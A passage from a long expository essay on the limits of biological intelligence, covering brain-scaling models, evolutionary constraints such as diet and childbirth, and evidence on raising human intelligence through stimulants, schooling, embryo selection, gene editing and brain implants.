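The axons that connect each fold of the cortex to the rest of the brain pass through an opening at the fold's base. With more folds, each opening gets narrower. Hofman cites a model by Prothero and Sundsten in which the total area of these openings peaks at a brain volume of 2,800 cubic centimetres, twice that of a human brain. In a larger brain, the cortex would gain surface but lose connections to the white matter below, so its regions would work together less well and respond more slowly.

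A second limit concerns the parts of the brain outside the cortex and its white matter, such as the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and the brainstem. Because white matter grows faster than the brain as a whole, it eventually crowds these parts out. Hofman's exponents and published figures imply roughly these volumes, in cubic centimetres:

Whole brain: 1,400, 3,500, 5,000, 7,000, 8,750

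Parts outside the cortex: 260, 370, 330, 190, 0

These parts are largest in a brain of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, and a brain of about 8,750 would have no room for them. Hofman thinks a primate brain reaches its maximum processing capacity at 3,500. He expects a larger brain to be less efficient because it would be less able to integrate the work of its different parts.

The model shows when some parts of the brain would start to shrink as the brain grows, but not how much the shrinkage would harm thinking. In a brain of 5,000 cubic centimetres, the parts outside the cortex would be smaller than at their peak but still larger than in people today, and the cortex with its white matter would be about four times its present size.

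Hofman puts the best brain size at two to three times that of a modern human brain. Yet he argued in *Brain evolution in hominids* (2001), and again in 2014, that human evolution had nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. Both claims could be right if the extra volume brought very small gains, but he does not estimate how large the gains would be.

### One design or all brains

Hofman assumes that a larger primate brain would follow the same pattern as existing ones. No living primate has a brain larger than a human's, so his maximum is about two and a half times the size of the largest brain in his data. He acknowledges that new structures or more specialised areas could evolve, but he sees no way for the present design to improve gradually.

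The number of neurons in a brain depends on its design as well as its size. In rodents, neurons get larger as the brain grows, so a brain twice as heavy has only about 60 percent more neurons. In primates, most neurons stay small, and the number roughly doubles. Scientific American reports that a human brain fits about 100 billion neurons into 1.4 kilograms, whereas a rodent brain with that many would weigh 45 kilograms. (Later counts put the human figure closer to 86 billion.) By the same rule, a 1.4-kilogram rodent brain would have about 10 billion neurons.

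Someone who had studied only rodents would therefore have set the limit for a human-sized brain far too low. Primates exceeded that limit without replacing neurons or breaking any physical law. This kind of improvement may not be repeatable many times, because channel noise limits how small neurons and axons can become, but Hofman's figures cannot rule out a different kind.

The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth observes that the circuits for tasks such as vision, smell and navigation have the same basic arrangement in honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals. This is a reason to doubt that a much better design exists, since a solution that very different animals arrive at may be hard to improve. However, all of these animals build their circuits from neurons, so the similarity is little evidence of what other components could do. It is also weaker evidence about abstract reasoning than about vision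 and navigation.

Cochrane and colleagues' estimate has a different gap, because they deliberately leave out whether a brain uses clever algorithms and count only how much memory it can compare and how quickly. On that measure, learning long division makes a person no more intelligent, even though it may cut the time a problem takes from an hour to a minute. A limit on the speed of neurons therefore limits the problems a brain can solve only if people have already found the best methods.

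Laughlin, whose work on noisy axons provides some of the best evidence for a physical limit, doubts that brains face a hard limit like the speed of light. He thinks it more likely that larger brains bring diminishing returns, so that investing in them becomes "less and less worthwhile". The demands of extra wiring and the flatness of the plateau in Cochrane and colleagues' model fit this view. In their model and Hofman's, performance also falls beyond a certain size, but that size depends on the brain design modelled and could change with a different design.

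The peak is therefore a pseudo-maximum, set by how neurons work rather than by the physics of information. Levy and Calvert calculate that a neuron uses about 100 million times the theoretical minimum energy for each bit it computes.

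## Why evolution may have stopped below the limit

The human brain has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres, well below the 3,500 that Hofman estimates as the maximum for a primate. Natural selection favours traits that increase fitness, the number of surviving descendants an animal leaves. The human brain may have stopped growing because a larger one would have reduced fitness more than the added intelligence raised it.

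Suppose that each extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain helps its owner find food and avoid danger, and so raises the number of surviving children by these percentages:

5, 4, 3, 2, 1

Suppose also that feeding each extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain lowers the number by 2.5 percent. The brain will grow by 300 cubic centimetres and then stop, because the next 100 would raise the number by 2 percent but lower it by 2.5. Selection has then reached an equilibrium, where the reproductive benefit of a little more intelligence equals the reproductive loss. If food became plentiful and the loss fell to 0.5 percent, all five enlargements would increase the number on balance, even with no change in the neurons.

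Schoenemann (2013) reports in *Hominid Brain Evolution* that mammals of the same body size can differ at least tenfold in brain size, and suggests that the best size for a species depends heavily on how it lives. For example, bats that hunt in open spaces, where flying takes a lot of energy but little thought, have relatively small brains.

### Equilibrium and local peaks

An equilibrium of this kind may be the best possible design for leaving descendants. At a local peak, the kind of trap Chalmers considered for minds, a better design exists even by that standard. Suppose that the gradual changes leading to it would give these levels of fitness:

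10, 9, 7, 9, 14

A population at 10 will stay there, because individuals at 9 leave fewer descendants and their genes die out before anyone reaches 14.

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) gives the appendix as an example. Before surgery existed, people would probably have been better off without one, since appendicitis often killed the young. But a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so evolution could not remove it gradually.

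How people could raise intelligence depends on whether evolution stopped at an equilibrium or a local peak. At an equilibrium, a small change can make a brain more intelligent, and people only have to accept its drawbacks. To leave a local peak, they would have to make several changes at once.

Some useful mutations may also still be uncommon simply because they are recent and selection has not had time to spread them. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it. With a 10 percent advantage, it takes 92 generations. They describe the mutation as recessive, but the figures fit one that helps even in a single copy. A recessive mutation would spread far more slowly while it was rare.

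### The cost of food

Neurons use about the same amount of energy in different species, so the cost of a brain rises in proportion to their number, according to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*. At about 6 billionths of a kilocalorie per neuron per day, 86 billion neurons use roughly 520 kilocalories. (This is equivalent to 25 watts, well above Hofman's figure of 15.)

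*Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* (Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel, 2012) estimates how many hours a day a primate would have to eat to support both its body and its brain. In their model, the body's energy needs rise with its mass to the power of 0.75, but hourly energy intake rises only with mass to the power of 0.526. Doubling an animal's mass therefore raises its needs by 68 percent and its hourly intake by 44 percent, so it has to eat for about 17 percent longer. A great ape that already spends much of the day eating has little time left to feed a larger brain. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel think *Homo erectus* probably escaped this limit by cooking, which lets people get more energy from food in less time.

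Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues dispute this in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (2016). They point out that the exponent of 0.526 comes from ten living primates that eat mostly plants, whereas early humans ate more meat. In their model, hourly intake doesn't depend on body size. A 110-kilogram gorilla with 33 billion neurons needs about 3,700 kilocalories a day, of which only about 200 go to its brain. If it weighed 100 kilograms, the same food could support 60 billion neurons, about as many as *Homo erectus* had. Cornélio and colleagues conclude that diet is unlikely to have forced a choice between a large body and a large brain. But losing 10 kilograms could be a serious disadvantage for a gorilla that has to fight rivals, so their example may show only that the extra neurons need little energy.

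They also argue that fire came too late. The earliest strong evidence that humans controlled it is about 790,000 years old, while some human ancestors had brains of more than 800 cubic centimetres well over a million years ago. Traces of earlier fires may not have survived, so this evidence counts only moderately against the cooking explanation. It counts less against a food limit in general, because in Cornélio and colleagues' model the number of neurons an animal can support depends mainly on how much energy it gets per hour of foraging. Early humans could have raised that with better tools or more meat.

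### Childbirth and slow development

A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn used the term "obstetrical dilemma" for the conflict between the wide pelvis needed to deliver a large head and the narrow one needed to walk efficiently. He suggested that humans resolve it by giving birth while the baby is still immature. *Take it to the limit* (2023) reports that a human newborn's brain is 28 percent the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43 percent in other primates. If human babies matched that average, their brains would be 54 percent larger at birth and their heads about 15 percent wider.

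Critics of the obstetrical dilemma doubt that wider hips make walking less efficient. One small study of US students found no link between hip width and the energy they used to walk. Critics also blame modern lifestyles and poor obstetric practice for many difficult births.

Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, reply that a second analysis of the students' data did find a weak link among the women. In separate data from 348 trials with 23 women and a computer model of their muscles, wider hips were associated with higher energy use. About a third of the effect remained after Grunstra and colleagues allowed for weight, height and speed. They add that a wide birth canal also raises the risk that the pelvic floor muscles will fail to support the organs above them. The case for a trade-off therefore does not depend only on the evidence about walking, which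 is weak.

Grunstra and colleagues also use a model to explain why some births remain obstructed. Widening every woman's birth canal slightly would protect the few whose babies would otherwise get stuck, but slightly raise the risk of pelvic floor problems for all the others. Selection balances these effects, which leaves some women with a canal that is too narrow.

A rival hypothesis from 2012 holds that birth happens when the fetus starts to need more energy than its mother can supply. *Humans as inverted bats* (2019) argues that researchers often wrongly treat such explanations as alternatives. An energy shortage could trigger birth even if walking and childbirth shaped the pelvis.

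Neither explanation sets a firm limit on the adult brain. In *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern* (2022), computer simulations suggest that australopithecines, early human relatives with brains about a third the size of ours, already gave birth to babies with relatively immature brains. Adult brains then tripled in size, because much of their growth could take place after birth.

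Bostrom and Sandberg note two drawbacks of growing a more developed brain: the brain uses 60 percent of a newborn's energy, and a longer childhood was far more dangerous for hunter-gatherers than it is now. If 2 percent of children died each year, three more years of childhood would kill about 6 percent of those who would otherwise have reached adulthood. To make up for this, the more developed brain would have to increase the number of surviving children by more than 6 percent. In rich countries today, only about one in 10,000 schoolchildren dies each year, so a longer childhood would cause very few additional deaths.

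### Costs within thinking itself

In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig looked for mental as well as physical drawbacks to greater mental ability. Researchers had improved memory in mice by increasing the activity of a single gene for a brain receptor. Hills and Hertwig asked why such a small change had not spread in nature if it was purely beneficial. They argued that more memory or attention is not always better.

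One reason is that a person has to decide when to stop. Suppose that someone works on a task for t seconds, with diminishing returns, and then takes 5 seconds to switch to another. In Hills and Hertwig's example, the average gain per second is:

(1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5)

This is 0.075 if the person switches after 1 second, 0.104 after 3 seconds, 0.067 after 10 and 0.04 after 20. A graph of these values is an upside-down U that peaks at about 3 seconds. A drug that lengthens attention would help someone who usually switches after 1 second but harm someone who usually switches after 3.

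Some experiments with stimulants fit this pattern. In one, modafinil improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamine raised the scores of weaker performers on a word-association task and lowered those of stronger ones. The modafinil result could also mean that participants with higher IQs had little room to improve on the test, but that would not explain why amphetamine lowered some scores.

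Hills and Hertwig's other reason is that improving one ability may harm another. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria described a man, Solomon Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no clear limit. But he had trouble recognising faces, because he noticed every change of expression and so the same face kept looking different to him. Hills and Hertwig suggest that such a detailed memory may get in the way of generalising. This is one unusual case, and his memory may not have caused the difficulty.

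They argue that an evolved balance makes such losses likely. Suppose two abilities share 100 units of a resource, and performance in each equals the square root of its share. An equal split gives each ability a performance of 7.1. A 70–30 split gives 8.4 and 5.5, so one ability gains 1.3 and the other loses 1.6.

But this argument depends on a fixed budget. If better nutrition or a larger brain raised the total to 120 units, both abilities could rise to 7.7. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, which is hard to explain if abilities mainly compete. Hills and Hertwig give good reasons to expect side effects from raising one ability alone, but those reasons apply less strongly to changes that improve the brain as a whole.

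### Bostrom and Sandberg's test

Bostrom and Sandberg had already used the same question to test any proposed enhancement. They ask why people did not evolve it if it is so good. A proposal passes if there is a convincing answer, and they describe three kinds of answer.

Conditions may have changed since human brains evolved. Slightly prolonging brain growth in infancy would have been dangerous when food was scarce, but might be worthwhile now. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) suggest that people might benefit from better abstract reasoning even if it left less of the brain for smell or navigation.

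People may also value things that selection does not favour. For example, people want contraception even though it lowers fitness. Greater mathematical ability could be another example if it improved people's lives but left them with fewer children.

Finally, evolution may have been unable to produce the enhancement. It works with proteins in water, so it could hardly have made silicon chips to assist neurons, however useful they might have been. It may also have been stuck at a local peak, where the intermediate steps towards a better design would have reduced fitness.

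If none of these answers fits, Bostrom and Sandberg expect the enhancement to have a hidden drawback. For example, they are cautious about drugs that reduce the need for sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions.

The test's weakness is that plausible stories about the distant past are easy to invent and hard to check. Bostrom and Sandberg partly allow for this by treating a case as uncertain when plausible stories conflict, and they still want clinical trials. Passing the test removes one reason to expect failure but doesn't show how large the improvement would be.

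### Evidence that room remains

Brain size explains little of the difference in mental ability between people. Bostrom and Sandberg give a correlation of about 0.33 between the two, and the 2021 version of their argument gives 0.4. Large brain-scan studies have generally found weaker correlations, of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so in these studies brain volume accounts for about 4 to 9 percent of the variation in test scores.

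The other 91 to 96 percent of the variation in IQ scores must come from something else, such as how the brain connects its regions, what a person has learned, or errors in the tests. If the correlation between brain volume and IQ is 0.3, scores among people with the same brain volume would still have a standard deviation of 14.3, compared with 15 in the whole population. Many people with average-sized brains therefore score above 130. An ordinary brain could probably become much more capable without growing, but this evidence can't show that any brain could outperform the best existing ones.

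Harmful mutations are a reason to think evolution may have left human brains below the biological limit on intelligence. Every child is born with dozens of new mutations, most of which have no effect. A few are slightly harmful, and selection removes these slowly. On average, a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.1 percent stays in the population for about 1,000 generations. If each child acquired one new mutation of this kind, people would eventually carry about 1,000 of them each.

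A large share of human genes help build and run the brain, so some of this damage probably affects intelligence. Genetic studies have found that people who carry more of the rare mutations that disable important genes score slightly lower on intelligence tests, on average. A person with none of these mutations might be more intelligent than anyone alive, even without a new brain design. Nobody knows how much more intelligent, because no one has ever had such a genome and the effects of many small mutations may not simply add up.

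### The argument from hominid evolution

Yudkowsky argues that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, and fossil brain sizes are consistent with this. *Australopithecus africanus* had a brain of about 460 cubic centimetres some 2.7 million years ago. Early members of the *Homo erectus* group had about 850 by 1.8 million years ago, and *Homo sapiens* had about 1,350 by 200,000 years ago. The earlier step took about 230,000 years for each 100 cubic centimetres of growth, and the later one about 320,000. By this measure, brain growth slowed a little, but far less than tenfold. Cornélio and colleagues find that a straight line describes the whole expansion, so the absolute growth rate stayed about the same while the percentage rate fell.

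If the pressure to evolve larger brains was constant, each increase in size must have helped survival and reproduction nearly as much as the one before. But the pressure may have risen. Better tools and food made a large brain easier to support, and language could have made intelligence more useful. Brains could then have grown steadily despite diminishing returns. Brain volume is also a poor measure of intelligence, as the weak correlation between the two among living people suggests.

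A more basic objection is that gains in fitness don't measure gains in intelligence. The fossils suggest that people with larger brains left more descendants, but they don't show how much better those people were at solving problems. Someone only slightly better than a rival at making alliances may win most of the contests between them, so a small gain in intelligence can bring a large gain in fitness.

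The end of brain growth does not by itself show that intelligence had reached its limit. Evolution can stop favouring intelligence, or even select against it, while more of it would still help people solve problems. Bostrom and Sandberg note that in many modern societies, people with higher IQs have had fewer children.

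## How far drugs, genetics and implants could raise human intelligence

If evolution left human brains some room for improvement, people could try to raise intelligence by taking drugs, staying in school longer, choosing or editing embryos, or connecting brains to computers. The methods that already work bring small gains, and the ones that might bring large gains are still hypothetical.

### Stimulants

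Many healthy people take stimulants such as methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamine (the active ingredient in Adderall) to help them study or work. Methylphenidate raises the levels of dopamine and norepinephrine, two chemicals that carry signals between neurons, by making cells reabsorb them more slowly.

The most favourable result comes from a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many trials, by Repantis and colleagues. According to *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, it found that methylphenidate improved memory but had no significant effect on attention or on executive function, the ability to plan and control one's actions. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a review of several kinds of enhancement, puts the memory benefit at 1.4 standard deviations. A gain that large in general intelligence would equal 21 IQ points, but a better memory is a much narrower improvement. *The impact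 of neuroscience on society* reports that the benefit appears mainly when people try to recall something after a delay, so the drugs may help the brain store what it has learned rather than reason.

Individual trials have often found less. *Enhancement stimulants* describes a placebo-controlled trial of Adderall that found no effect on any of its many measures, including executive function, memory and creativity. The trial was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, conventionally half a standard deviation (7.5 points on the IQ scale), but could have missed a smaller one. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* also found no cognitive benefit over a range of doses, although participants felt better. Many scored at or near the maximum on the attention test even without the drug, which left little room for that test to show an improvement.

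Stimulants have quickly diminishing returns. Raising the dose does not keep increasing the benefit, and people who already perform well may gain nothing or do worse, as in the amphetamine experiment that Hills and Hertwig cite. *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil work no better than exercise, sleep or computer training.

### Schooling

The evidence for schooling is stronger. In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob published a meta-analysis of studies that try to separate the effect of education on intelligence from the tendency of more intelligent people to stay in school longer. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* reports that the meta-analysis covered 142 estimates from more than 600,000 people, and that an extra year of education raised IQ scores by about 1 to 5 points.

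The size of the gain depends on the stage of education and on the method researchers used to measure it:

| Comparison | Gain per extra year (IQ points) |
|---|---|
| Children of nearly the same age, some of whom started school a year earlier | 5.23 |
| People who had an extra year of basic education | 2.06 |
| People who had an extra year of higher education | 1.20 |

These figures may show diminishing returns, but each comes from a different research method, so part of the decline could come from differences between the methods.

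The estimate for higher education is the least secure. Researchers get it by comparing people who had similar test scores as children but different amounts of education afterwards. A childhood score depends partly on luck, so this comparison doesn't fully remove earlier differences. Suppose future university students are already 10 points ahead at age 11, and matching people by childhood score removes only 9 of those points. The remaining point will look like a benefit of university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* reanalysed data of this kind and found that the effect of higher education shrank once the model allowed for unreliable scores.

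It is also unclear whether education raises intelligence or only some of the skills that tests measure. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, followed 1,091 people who took an intelligence test at age 11 and ten other tests at age 70. People with more education did better on some of the later tests, but the pattern fitted improvements in particular skills rather than in the general ability that all the tests have in common. Particular skills, such as long division, can still be very useful.

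In countries where nearly everyone finishes secondary school, the only years of schooling left to add are those with the smallest measured effect. At 1.2 IQ points a year, four more years would add less than 5 points and take up a tenth of a 40-year career.

### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and parents can have a laboratory read the DNA of each one. The laboratory then calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the estimated effects of many genetic variants on a trait. If parents choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence, the gain they can expect over an average embryo is:

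expected gain = expected best of n draws × usable standard deviation

The expected best of n draws is how many standard deviations above average the highest-scoring of n embryos typically is. The usable standard deviation is the spread among the embryos, in IQ points, in the part of intelligence the score can predict.

IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so its variance, the square of that, is 225. Suppose that half of this variance comes from genetic variants whose effects simply add up. About half of that genetic variance occurs among children of the same parents, and the rest is between families. A score that captured all of these effects would therefore have a usable standard deviation of:

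√(225 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5 IQ points

A real score captures much less. The table compares this perfect score with a weak one that explains only 5 percent of the differences in IQ across the population, which gives a usable standard deviation of about 2.4 points:

| Embryos | Expected best (standard deviations) | Gain with perfect score | Gain with weak score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
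| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 7.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 28.9 | 9.1 |

Choosing the best of 1,000 embryos instead of the best of 10 only about doubles the gain. Returns diminish because each additional embryo is less likely to beat the best so far, just as engineers who try designs at random set fewer and fewer records. The gain also has a ceiling, because a couple's embryos can contain only the genetic variants that the couple carries, apart from new mutations.

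A better score helps more than a larger number of embryos. The gain is proportional to the square root of the variance the score explains, so raising that variance from 5 percent to 20 would double the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos, from 3.6 IQ points to 7.3. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, estimated that common genetic variants could explain at least 33 percent, which gave an upper limit of about 9 points for the best of ten.

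Scores for most traits are still far from that limit. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) cites calculations that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to change a trait by one standard deviation. The best of that many embryos would score about four standard deviations above their average, so each standard deviation in score must predict a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation in the trait. At that accuracy, choosing the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by 5 or 6 points.

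Actual parents should expect less, because they often have fewer than ten usable embryos and the best one may not lead to a birth. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* notes that scores also perform differently across populations and environments. Part of a score's apparent accuracy can come from the homes parents provide, which doesn't help predict how siblings will differ.

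Companies already sell this kind of screening in some countries, mostly to reduce the risk of disease. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls it experimental and says most of the evidence comes from modelling, not clinical outcomes. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, says the screening is not part of standard care and professional societies have warned that it isn't ready. The children born after screening are too young for anyone to compare the predictions with their adult test scores.

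Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, concluded that embryo selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the following 50 years, though large effects could build up over several generations.

### A person with all the favourable variants

In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), the physicist Stephen Hsu argues that the right combination of genetic variants people already carry could eventually produce someone far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. Hsu later co-founded a company that tests embryos.

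In his example, 10,000 variants each lower intelligence by the same small amount, and each has a frequency of 10 percent. An average person then has about 1,000 of them. The number varies by chance, and each standard deviation of intelligence corresponds to about 33 variants, so a person three standard deviations above average has about 900. If the effects keep adding up in the same way, a person with none would be about 30 standard deviations above average:

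1,000 / 33 = 30

Hsu's best-known figure is 100 standard deviations, the square root of 10,000. He gets it by ignoring how common the variants are, and the figure fits variants with a frequency of 50 percent better than the rarer ones in his example. Even 30 standard deviations is far more than the 6 he suggests for John von Neumann. Converting these figures to IQ points makes little sense, because no population includes anyone that far above average.

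If 10,000 variants each have a frequency of 10 percent, the chance that a person has none of them is about 1 in 10^458, so the fact that no such person has ever existed is not evidence against Hsu.

Hsu's main evidence that these combinations could work comes from breeding. Over more than 100 generations, breeders selected some maize for high oil content and some for low, until the two strains differed by 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, whereas farm chickens lay almost one a day. In both cases selection moved a trait well outside its original range. But the maize figure measures the gap between the two strains, so neither moved that far from the original. A hundred human generations would also take two or three thousand years.

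The weakest step is the assumption that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up. Hsu gives a good reason why they mostly do among living people. Two variants that each have a frequency of 10 percent occur together only 1 percent of the time, so any special effect of the combination explains little of the difference between people.

However, this reason applies only within the range found in living people. In his example, nearly everyone alive would have between 800 and 1,200 harmful variants, while the prediction is about a person with none. The benefit of removing variants could grow in a straight line from 1,200 variants down to 800 and level off at 600, and no study of living people would reveal the levelling off. The physical limits of neurons would still apply.

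Side effects are another problem, since most genetic variants affect more than one trait. Hens bred to lay many eggs often break bones, partly because they use so much calcium to make eggshells. The human brain evolved under limits set by food, childbirth and health, so it could develop similar weaknesses if breeders or doctors pushed one ability to an extreme.

The number of variants is uncertain too. Hsu estimated it by comparing the genomes of several thousand people, and he acknowledges that the random error was somewhat larger than the effect he was looking for. If there were only 1,000 variants, the same calculation would give about 10 standard deviations, which would still exceed anyone in history. His conclusion therefore depends less on the exact number of variants than on whether their effects keep adding up.

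### Editing many variants at once

Parents who choose among embryos depend on chance to produce a good combination of genetic variants, while gene editing could change selected variants directly. If every edit had the same effect, twice as many edits would bring twice the gain, but doubling the gain from choosing among ten embryos would take hundreds of embryos.

Visscher and colleagues modelled the effects of editing up to ten genetic variants in an average embryo. They took variants that large genetic studies had linked to a disease or trait, assumed that each one caused the difference, and ranked them by the size of the effect and by how common the unfavourable version was. In the model, editing reduced the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10 percent to 0.2 percent, and that of Alzheimer's disease from 5 percent to less than 0.6 percent. Five edits lowered LDL cholesterol by about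 five standard deviations.

The researchers did not model intelligence, although they consider large changes in it conceivable. Cholesterol is a poor guide to intelligence because a few rare variants have very large effects on cholesterol. Most variants change a trait by less than 1 percent of a standard deviation. With effects that small, a gain of 15 IQ points, or one standard deviation, would take at least 100 genetic changes. Returns would also diminish, because gene editing would presumably start with the variants that have the largest effects.

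Visscher and colleagues give many reasons why real results would fall short of their model. Nobody can yet make this many precise edits in an embryo, and researchers know few of the variants that actually cause differences in complex traits. A variant linked to a trait may only be near the one that affects it. If half the edits changed the wrong variants, the gain in a trait such as blood pressure would be half as large. If the original studies had overestimated the effects by 10 percent, the gain would fall by about 10 percent.

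Edits can also cause harm. If each one had a 20 percent chance of causing an unintended mutation elsewhere in the genome, 100 edits would cause 20 such mutations on average. Even perfect edits might produce an embryo that could not survive, because no one can reliably predict how a new combination of variants would affect development.

Visscher and colleagues think that editing tens or hundreds of genetic variants could become technically possible in about 30 years, but they say it is highly uncertain whether this would be practical. They discuss a safeguard that would allow only combinations of variants that already occur naturally. Editing within that limit could bring more people up to the level of those with the most favourable genomes today, but it would exclude the unprecedented combinations in Hsu's argument.

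### Brain implants

A brain implant records neural activity with electrodes, and software translates it into text or movement. Elon Musk, the founder of the implant company Neuralink, says that people have a "bandwidth problem" because they cannot communicate through their fingers as fast as they think. Zheng and Meister argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that thought itself is the slow part.

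They measure behaviour in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. An expert typist writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Other tasks give similar results:

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
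| Playing the video game *StarCraft* professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

The usual figure of "about 10 bits a second" is therefore only a rough average, but every rate in the table is tiny compared with the roughly one billion bits a second the senses take in.

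Implants have worked at the lower end of this range. Zheng and Meister cite a 2021 system that turned imagined handwriting into 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second. A 2023 system decoded speech at up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits a second by the same method. That is faster than the average of 51 words a minute that Finnish researchers found among 168,000 typists (The New York Times, 2024). Such an implant could transform life for someone who cannot speak or move, but a healthy person can already talk faster.

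Better implants may eventually become faster than fingers and voices, but they would speed up only part of most tasks. One competitor set a record by solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded in 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds spent inspecting the cube. An implant that let him make every move instantly would make him at most 2.3 times as fast.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals that keep people upright and help them catch themselves when they trip, and that including these would raise their estimate enormously. But he found their argument convincing for conscious tasks, which matter most for solving problems.

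Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, questioned whether people process information at a fixed rate. When people followed a moving target, they processed information faster as the task got harder. This suggests that people may have some spare capacity in easy tasks, but not that they could process information thousands of times faster.

Matt Angle, who heads the implant maker Paradromics, replied in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that it takes about 465 bits a second just to describe the posture of 14 groups of joints. He argues that implants that carry more data are worth building because people want to see and move as well as make choices. His company would benefit if others agreed. His argument is about restoring experience and control, and he largely accepts that people make decisions slowly.

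Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that the existing estimates come from people using their bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of thought that is never expressed outwardly, and nobody knows how fast it might be. Jiang expects extra electrodes to help at first by making decoding more accurate. Later gains would depend more on how quickly a person can form an intention and confirm that the decoded message is what they meant.

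A higher data rate would not necessarily make anyone more intelligent. Specifying one of 32 possible chess moves takes only 5 bits, but a grandmaster may spend half an hour choosing it. An implant that transmitted the move instantly would save perhaps a second and would not improve the move.

Adding storage may not help much either. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits a second, day and night for 100 years, would take in less than 4 gigabytes, while the brain's synapses could hold up to about 50 terabytes. People forget a great deal, though, so an implant that improved recall could still be useful. Copying a skill from one brain to another looks harder. Jiang notes that a pianist's skill depends on the pianist's own hands, muscles and senses, so a copied pattern of brain activity would have to match the recipient's.

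An implant would probably have to do some of the thinking itself to raise intelligence substantially. External computers already do this for anyone who can type a question. An implant could make communicating with a computer faster and easier, but much of the added intelligence would still be in the computer.

### Whether enhancement feeds back on itself

Enhancement would produce an intelligence explosion only if enhanced people found better methods faster than the problem got harder. With genetic methods, each generation would take 25 to 30 years, because a child has to grow up and become a researcher. In Chalmers's example, intelligence increases by 10 percent per generation and takes 49 generations to increase a hundredfold. At 25 years per generation, that would take 1,225 years.

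The gains could still add up over generations. If two people who each gained 11.5 points from selection had children together, the children would start with most of that advantage and could gain more from another round of selection. At 11.5 points every 25 years, average scores would rise by almost half a point a year. But a selected person who had children with an unselected partner would pass on only about half the advantage.

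Even one generation of embryo selection could have a noticeable effect on research, because a small rise in average IQ produces a large rise in the number of people with very high IQs. If every couple chose the best of ten embryos using a perfect genetic predictor of IQ, more than five times as many people would have an IQ above 145 by today's standards. If only 1 percent of births involved this selection, the number would rise by less than 5 percent. Either way, children born in 2027 would not begin research careers until the 2050s.

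Scientists might shorten the cycle by turning stem cells from embryos into eggs and sperm and using these to make new embryos, which could fit several generations of selection into a few years. Researchers have bred mice from eggs made out of stem cells, but human eggs are harder to make. Higher intelligence in one generation would not speed up work on the next, because the embryos in between would never grow up to do research. Nobody could test whether the polygenic score still worked until the final embryos grew up, and those people would be many generations of selection away from the people whose data produced the score.

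Researchers can improve drugs and implants in less time than a child takes to grow up. But there is no sign that stimulants help people invent better stimulants, and even a very good one would act on the same brain. Implants are more likely to speed up their own improvement, because their users could help design faster chips and better software for the next version. The brain itself would change little, however, so more and more of the improvement would take place in the computer.

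## What a century of IQ scores shows

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about 30 IQ points over the past century, without any embryo selection or brain implants. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand who documented it in the 1980s. In several countries the rise has since slowed, stopped or turned into a decline. One possible explanation is that human brains are close to a ceiling, but there are several others.

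### How researchers measure the change

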